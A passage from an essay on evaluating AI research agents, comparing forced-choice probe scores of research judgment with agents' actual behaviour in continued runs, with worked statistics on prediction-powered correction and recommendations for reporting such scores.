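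It is also unclear how good the reviewer's judgment was, because the authors rejected both papers and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues could rule this out for most of their search agents, because those models usually recognized useful results too.

Neither agent ever had to say whether it would abandon its direction. The closest thing to a stated choice is each agent's plan. The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to evaluate three methods. It got basic positive results from the first, dropped the other two, and settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. New evidence can justify a change of plan, but here the evidence came from small or artificial datasets. The plans may have partly repeated the instructions, because the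 harness required 48 hours of exploration unless a subagent judged that less was enough.

Both agents also stopped early. By the original deadline, each had submitted a draft and a report in which it rated its own work "Weak Reject" and listed what it would do with more time. They still had more than half of their budget for model calls. Kirgis and colleagues then gave them another 24 hours. The persona agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs, and the method failed. The other agent submitted its final draft two hours before the new deadline, with another "Weak Reject" and 59% of its budget unspent. Comparing the listed next steps with what the agents did in the extra day would be a small test of whether they do what they say they would.

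Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, which automatically passed each rejection back to the agent. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for scaling up a solution. It also ended with a negative result and made no novel contribution.

Two projects are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team were already known to doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The results may also be out of date, because Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in TasteVal. But that improvement was on problems with a clear score and may not carry over to deciding when a research direction has failed.

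### Rules and other people's steps as the answer key

Other studies score agents' answers without having the agents do any research. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task on the "courage to quit", in which an agent reads the logs of an unproductive tuning effort and should recommend ending it. Someone else produced the logs, so the agent does not have to give up its own work.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, built a larger test called RD-Bench. It has 2,000 written research situations, each with one of ten types of decision. Each case describes the question, hypotheses, experiments and evidence so far, and the model picks an option, such as continuing, modifying, branching or abandoning a direction. A program generated the cases, and fixed rules set the correct answers.

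The table shows results on 500 test cases for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, and for a much smaller model that Zeng and colleagues trained on cases labeled by the same rules. The guessing column shows the accuracy expected from picking an option at random.

| Decision | Guessing | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Model trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, or keep going | 33% | 66% | 100% |
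| Change the research direction | 25% | 26% | 97% |
| Next action | 25% | 34% | 72% |
| Is the evidence sufficient | 33% | 34% | 100% |
| Ask the user to confirm | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All ten types | 30% | 36.4% | 89.4% |

DeepSeek's overall score of 36.4% is only slightly better than guessing. The model may have poor research judgment, or the rules may differ from what a sensible researcher would decide. The small model scored 89.4%, so the descriptions contain enough information to apply the rules, but it learned those rules from labeled examples. DeepSeek had to work out what the rules would favor from a prompt that gave the situation, the question and the options.

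Zeng and colleagues compared the rules with another source of answers only once, on 60 cases from an earlier version with three decision types. A model that had not seen the labels matched the rules in 15 cases (25%), close to the 23% expected by chance. Labels from experienced researchers could help tell poor judgment from unusual rules. For now, the score measures how well a model's answers match the rules. No agent acted on any of the answers, so the score provides no evidence about what the model would do in a run.

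*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the research steps that models propose with the steps that human researchers took. It uses 13,271 decisions reconstructed from the code histories behind 599 machine-learning papers. A model sees the first few decisions of a project and proposes the next one. Another model then scores the proposal from 0 to 4, with two points for acting on the same part of the project as the researchers did and two for making the same kind of change. For example, a proposal to remove a dataset when the researchers added one would match on the part but not on the change.

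Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 1.26 to 1.45, depending on how many earlier decisions it saw, and 1.56 to 1.70 when it also had general lessons drawn from the histories of other projects. So the model can learn something about how researchers proceed, but its proposals still differ substantially from the steps the researchers took.

The researchers' steps are also an imperfect standard for good decisions. By Gong and colleagues' labels, the researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of them. Several next steps may be equally reasonable at an early stage, and the code history leaves out ideas that researchers rejected before writing any code. Because the comparison is between a model's proposals and other people's steps, it can't show whether the model would take the step it proposed.

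### A budget the agent has to divide

Some existing systems come close to directly testing whether an agent's stated choices match its actual ones. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), several branches of an automated research run start from the same workspace. In each round, two branches are told to choose a different approach, and the others continue without that instruction. If the branches without the instruction often pursue different approaches, the agent has low self-agreement about its direction. An evaluator could also ask the agent, in a scratch copy made at the fork, which approach it would choose, then compare its answer with what those branches do.

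In other systems, the model's answer determines what happens next. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), a controller model reads the whole history of a project and replies with "explore", "exploit" or "stop", along with a goal for the next round. Asking the controller what it would choose is therefore the same as letting it choose. A mismatch could still arise if the work in that round does not follow the goal.

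Kanke proposes giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, with the chance to revise after the first results. The agent's ranking of the experiments would be its stated choice, and its spending would be its revealed choice. To test whether consequences matter, an evaluator could tell some copies of the agent that all five experiments will run and others that only the top two will. This would be cheap enough to repeat many times, since one agent working alone in Kanke's study cost about $15 per paper, including running its five experiments.

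The results would also bear on decisions about research priorities and spending, which AI companies have yet to hand over to agents. Kanke cites an assessment of four frontier AI companies covering February and March 2026, in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no sign that the companies leave these decisions to agents.

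## What a forced-choice score can be taken to show

Kanke's proposed test would make each choice use up part of an agent's fixed budget. For now, most scores of research judgment come from forced choices, and a typical result is that an agent picked the better option at 70% of its decision points. Each claim that readers may draw from this result needs its own evidence: that the model can recognize the better option, that it would recommend it, or that it will take it.

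### Recognizing, recommending and acting

Suppose the agent with the broken search tool has failed five times and should now answer from memory. It *recognizes* the better option if it picks "answer now" when an evaluator shows it that option beside "search again". It *recommends* the better option if it suggests answering to someone who asks for advice. It *acts* on the better option if it answers when the run continues without interruption.

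A forced choice measures recognition directly, as long as the evaluator has sound labels and presents the options in both orders, as Pan and colleagues did. The model doesn't have to think of the better option, because the evaluator supplies it.

To learn what a model recommends, an evaluator has to ask it for advice. The items in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) are messages from users unsure which of two actions to take, such as saving for old age or enjoying the present. One action in each item fits a statement like "I recommend that a person should be future oriented", and the other goes against it. Testing recognition is a poor substitute, since GPT-4o's advice often differed from its own ratings of the same scenario in Rakshit and colleagues' experiment. For an agent, the evaluator could ask an open question in a scratch copy, such as "What should happen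 next?", before showing any options. The reply would show whether the model raises the better option by itself.

Only continuations show directly what the agent does. Asking the model to predict its behavior gives another stated answer. Blandfort and Pawar began one of their questions with "Thinking about how you would ACTUALLY behave", yet the answers still predicted behavior poorly.

Psychologists have studied similar wordings in situational judgment tests, which describe a problem at work and ask people either what they *should* do or what they *would* do. *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance* reports results for 946 medical residents, who had little at stake, and 275 applicants to residency programs. Scores were lower under the "would do" wording, and applicants scored higher than residents. But *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational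 Judgment Test Performance and Validity* reports no important difference between the wordings among 2,184 candidates for medical college who were randomly assigned to one or the other. One plausible reason is that candidates who want a place give the ideal answer under either wording. A model trained to give good answers may do the same, so changing "should" to "would" doesn't guarantee that its answer predicts what it will do.

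### Correcting the score with a few runs

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent acts, but can't afford many continuations, might probe many states, continue the run from a few, and use those few to correct the probe score. In an invented example, the probe answer is right at 70% of 1,000 frozen states. The evaluator also lets the agent continue from 100 of them, chosen at random, with these results:

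| | Behavior right | Behavior wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Probe wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The agent takes the right action 55% of the time but scores 70% on the probe, so the probe score is 15 points too high. Probing at more states would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not close this gap. The probe score's *standard error*, the typical size of the error that comes from sampling, is already only 1.4 points.

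The obvious correction is to subtract the average difference between probe and behavior in the 100 paired states from the probe score. Let f be 1 if the probe is right at a state and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for behavior. The corrected estimate is

average of f over 1,000 states − average of (f − Y) over 100 states = 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this estimator into a general method for combining a few hard-to-collect measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly biased. Its standard error is the square root of Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N, where n is the number of continuations and N the number of probed states.

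In the example, f − Y is 1 at 25 states, −1 at 10 and 0 at the other 65. Its average is 0.15 and the average of its square is 0.35, so its variance is 0.35 − 0.15² = 0.3275. The variance of f is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.3275/100 + 0.21/1,000) = 0.059. Using only the 100 runs gives a smaller standard error, √(0.55 × 0.45/100) = 0.050. The formula treats the 100 states as separate from the 1,000. Allowing for the overlap lowers 0.059 to about 0.057, which is still larger than 0.050.

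The correction makes things worse because the probe and the behavior disagree at 35 of the 100 states. Each disagreement adds noise, and the probe gives too little information about the behavior to make up for it.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem by giving the probes a weight λ:

estimate = average of Y over the runs + λ × (average of f over 1,000 states − average of f over the 100 continued states).

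With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the probes, and with λ = 1, the estimate is the paired-difference version above. Suppose the probe was right at 75 of the 100 continued states but at 70% of all 1,000 states. The continued states would then probably be a little easier than average, which would make the estimate from the runs a little too high. Setting λ to 1 would lower that estimate by 5 points, and setting it to 0.28 would lower it by 1.4 points.

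The best weight is λ = Cov(f, Y) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)). The covariance is the share of states where both are right minus the share expected if they were unrelated, 0.45 − 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.065. The best weight is therefore 0.065 / (1.1 × 0.21) = 0.28. Using the probes at full weight beats using the runs alone only if the best weight is above 0.5, which is why the simple correction failed.

The weighted version reduces the variance by a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between f and Y. In the example, ρ = 0.065/√(0.21 × 0.2475) = 0.285, so the reduction is 0.081/1.1, or about 7%, and the standard error falls from 0.050 to 0.048. The evaluator could have reached the same precision without any probes by continuing from 108 states instead of 100, so the thousand probes replaced eight runs. Because f and Y are only weakly correlated, even unlimited probes would cut the variance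 by only 8%, worth about nine runs.

A probe more closely related to behavior can save much more. If both had been right at 48 of the 100 states, only the probe at 7, only the behavior at 7 and neither at 38, the correlation would be 0.72 and the same thousand probes would cut the variance by 47%. For the correlation to be that high, the agent would have to vary little from run to run, because no probe can predict differences between continuations from the same state. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) are also pessimistic about such savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*, though they study models that judge answers, not agents that predict their own actions.

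Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the same mathematics to machine translation, where human ratings are expensive and automatic scores are cheap. With many automatic scores, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the two, so it doesn't matter whether the correlation is positive or negative. An agent that reliably did the opposite of what it said would have a misleading probe score, but its answers would be very useful for estimating its behavior.

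The 7% also depends on the evaluator knowing the best weight, which in practice has to be estimated from the same few runs. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals always improve on those from the direct measurements alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, object that this guarantee holds only as the number of direct measurements becomes large. For normally distributed data, they show that the weighted version helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The correlation in the example is well above the threshold of 0.10 for 100 runs but does not exceed the threshold of 0.29 for 14 runs. These thresholds are only a rough guide here, because right-or-wrong outcomes are not normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also find that using the same runs to choose the weight and compute the estimate makes the confidence intervals too narrow. An evaluator can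 avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the runs and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, but this raises the threshold for 100 runs to 0.14.

### When probes and behavior rank agents differently

Probe scores can be too high by different amounts for different agents. This matters to someone choosing between two agents, who might not care about the error if it were the same for both. The next table gives the true rates for agent A, from the example, and agent B, a second invented agent.

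| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 50% |
| Only the probe right | 25% | 10% |
| Only the behavior right | 10% | 15% |
| Neither right | 20% | 25% |
| Probe score | 70% | 60% |
| Right behavior | 55% | 65% |

Agent A scores 10 points higher than agent B on the probes but 10 points lower in behavior. It fails to act on 25 of every 70 right answers, while agent B fails to act on only 10 of every 60.

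With 1,000 probes per agent, the standard error of the difference in probe scores is 2.1 points, so a 10-point lead would look conclusive even though the ranking is wrong. With 100 continuations per agent, the standard error of the difference in behavior is about 7 points, so a study could easily miss the true ranking. Reducing that error to 3.4 points takes 400 continuations per agent. Starting both agents from the same frozen states usually reduces the error too, because part of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Gao and colleagues found that comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient on their translation data.

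Gao and colleagues show that when two systems are compared, the amount of testing that proxy scores save depends on how well the difference between the systems' proxy scores on an input tracks the difference between the scores they stand in for. A forced-choice probe can fail at this even if it tracks each agent's behavior well. Suppose both agents answer and act rightly at easy states and wrongly at hard ones. Probe and behavior are then strongly correlated for each agent, but the probe may still not show which agent acts better at the states where they differ.

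I know of no published case in which two agents' probe scores and continuations from the same states rank them in opposite orders.

Li and colleagues found that two fast systems ranked in opposite orders on factual questions and on choice of action. Across 19,663 states, Torchcast-27B answered every factual question correctly more often than JEV (85.8% of states against 83.3%) but chose the right action less often (67.8% against 76.3%). Systems that score equally on one measure can also differ on another. On 300 coding states, JEV and Gemma-4-31B both chose the right action every time, but JEV answered 85.2% of the factual questions correctly and Gemma 97.1%. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' agents recognized useless results about equally well but differed in how often they then stopped searching.

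### When a good answer is enough

Defenders of forced choice can reply that judgment and conduct are different abilities, and that a test of one can be sound without measuring the other. Separate scores also help a developer decide what to fix. If an agent judges well but acts badly, the developer can change the harness or train the agent to act on its judgment, but neither will help much if the judgment itself is bad.

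A harness can also ask the question and carry out the answer, as in the rule that made agents answer after five useless results. Zhang and colleagues tried this rule, with the same settings, on a second task in which an agent had to verify 292 claims. Average success rose by 12.9 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain was larger than on the original questions, partly because a guess about a claim is right half the time. However, the harness made three to five extra model calls per question, and if each had cost as much as a tool call, telling the agents their budget would have been better.

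Li and colleagues' results suggest that this approach works when the harness asks a question that the model answers well and whose answer largely settles the action. In their generated states with explicit rules, whenever JEV's confidence in its first choice was below 0.7, software asked it again with its own factual answers in the prompt. This raised its accuracy from 79% to 93% and required a second request at only 38% of states. In the household simulator, where no explicit rule determined the action, telling JEV the correct next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16.3 points, but giving it its own answer about the sub-goal raised it by only 6.4 points. Both conditions are harder to meet for a choice between research directions than for a choice about a useless search result.

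The main objection to relying on forced-choice scores is that a deployed agent usually acts without being asked to choose. A probe identifies the decision point, lists the options and prompts the model to compare them. A deployed agent has to do all of this itself, and it may continue without recognizing that there is a decision to make. Evaluators who work from finished runs can also pick out the steps where a choice turned out to matter. During a live run, a harness has to probe at every step or predict which steps will matter, and for open-ended research it also has to generate the options.

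The objection rules out using a probe score to predict how an agent will behave when left alone. It is much weaker when the deployed software asks the same question, offers the same options and carries out the answer, because the agent's answer is then its action.

### What to state beside the score

Readers can judge which claim a score supports only if the evaluator publishes the exact wording of the question, including any instruction about declining to choose. In one version of Blandfort and Pawar's paired comparison, for example, a model could also reply "EQUAL". Readers also need the model's version and the date, since companies can change hosted models. When Li and colleagues repeated JEV's decisions five days later, 3.7% of 2,783 had changed.

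The evaluator should also state how much reasoning the model could do before it answered, and how much the agent does before it acts. At one extreme, researchers read off the model's *option probabilities* without letting it write anything. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) notes that these probabilities measure a statistical preference among the options but can't show how a model responds to a situation. The researchers therefore also had models write out their reasoning and then choose. They reported the share of valid responses beside the score, because a score computed only from valid responses can look good even if the model often fails to give one.

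The more often an agent takes an action outside the menu when it continues freely, the less a forced choice can describe it. If a model sorts the free actions into options, the evaluator should name that model and test it for bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that replacing the judging model can change a score even when the responses stay the same. Stronger judges were less biased towards an answer's position or length, but some bias remained. They recommend publishing the results of bias tests and a record of the procedure, including what happened when software could not read a judge's reply.

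Self-agreement belongs beside the score too, and a second continuation from each state that the evaluator continues anyway is enough to estimate it.

Finally, the evaluator should continue the run from a random subsample of the probed states and publish all four counts from the two-by-two table. The subsample has to be random because the correction assumes that the continued states resemble the rest, and hard states can differ greatly from the others. Li and colleagues found 141 states where all 14 competent fast systems read every fact correctly and still chose wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly at 88% of all states but at only 40% of these. From the four counts, a reader can calculate the probe score, the rate of right behavior and the correlation between them, and work out how many runs further probing could replace.
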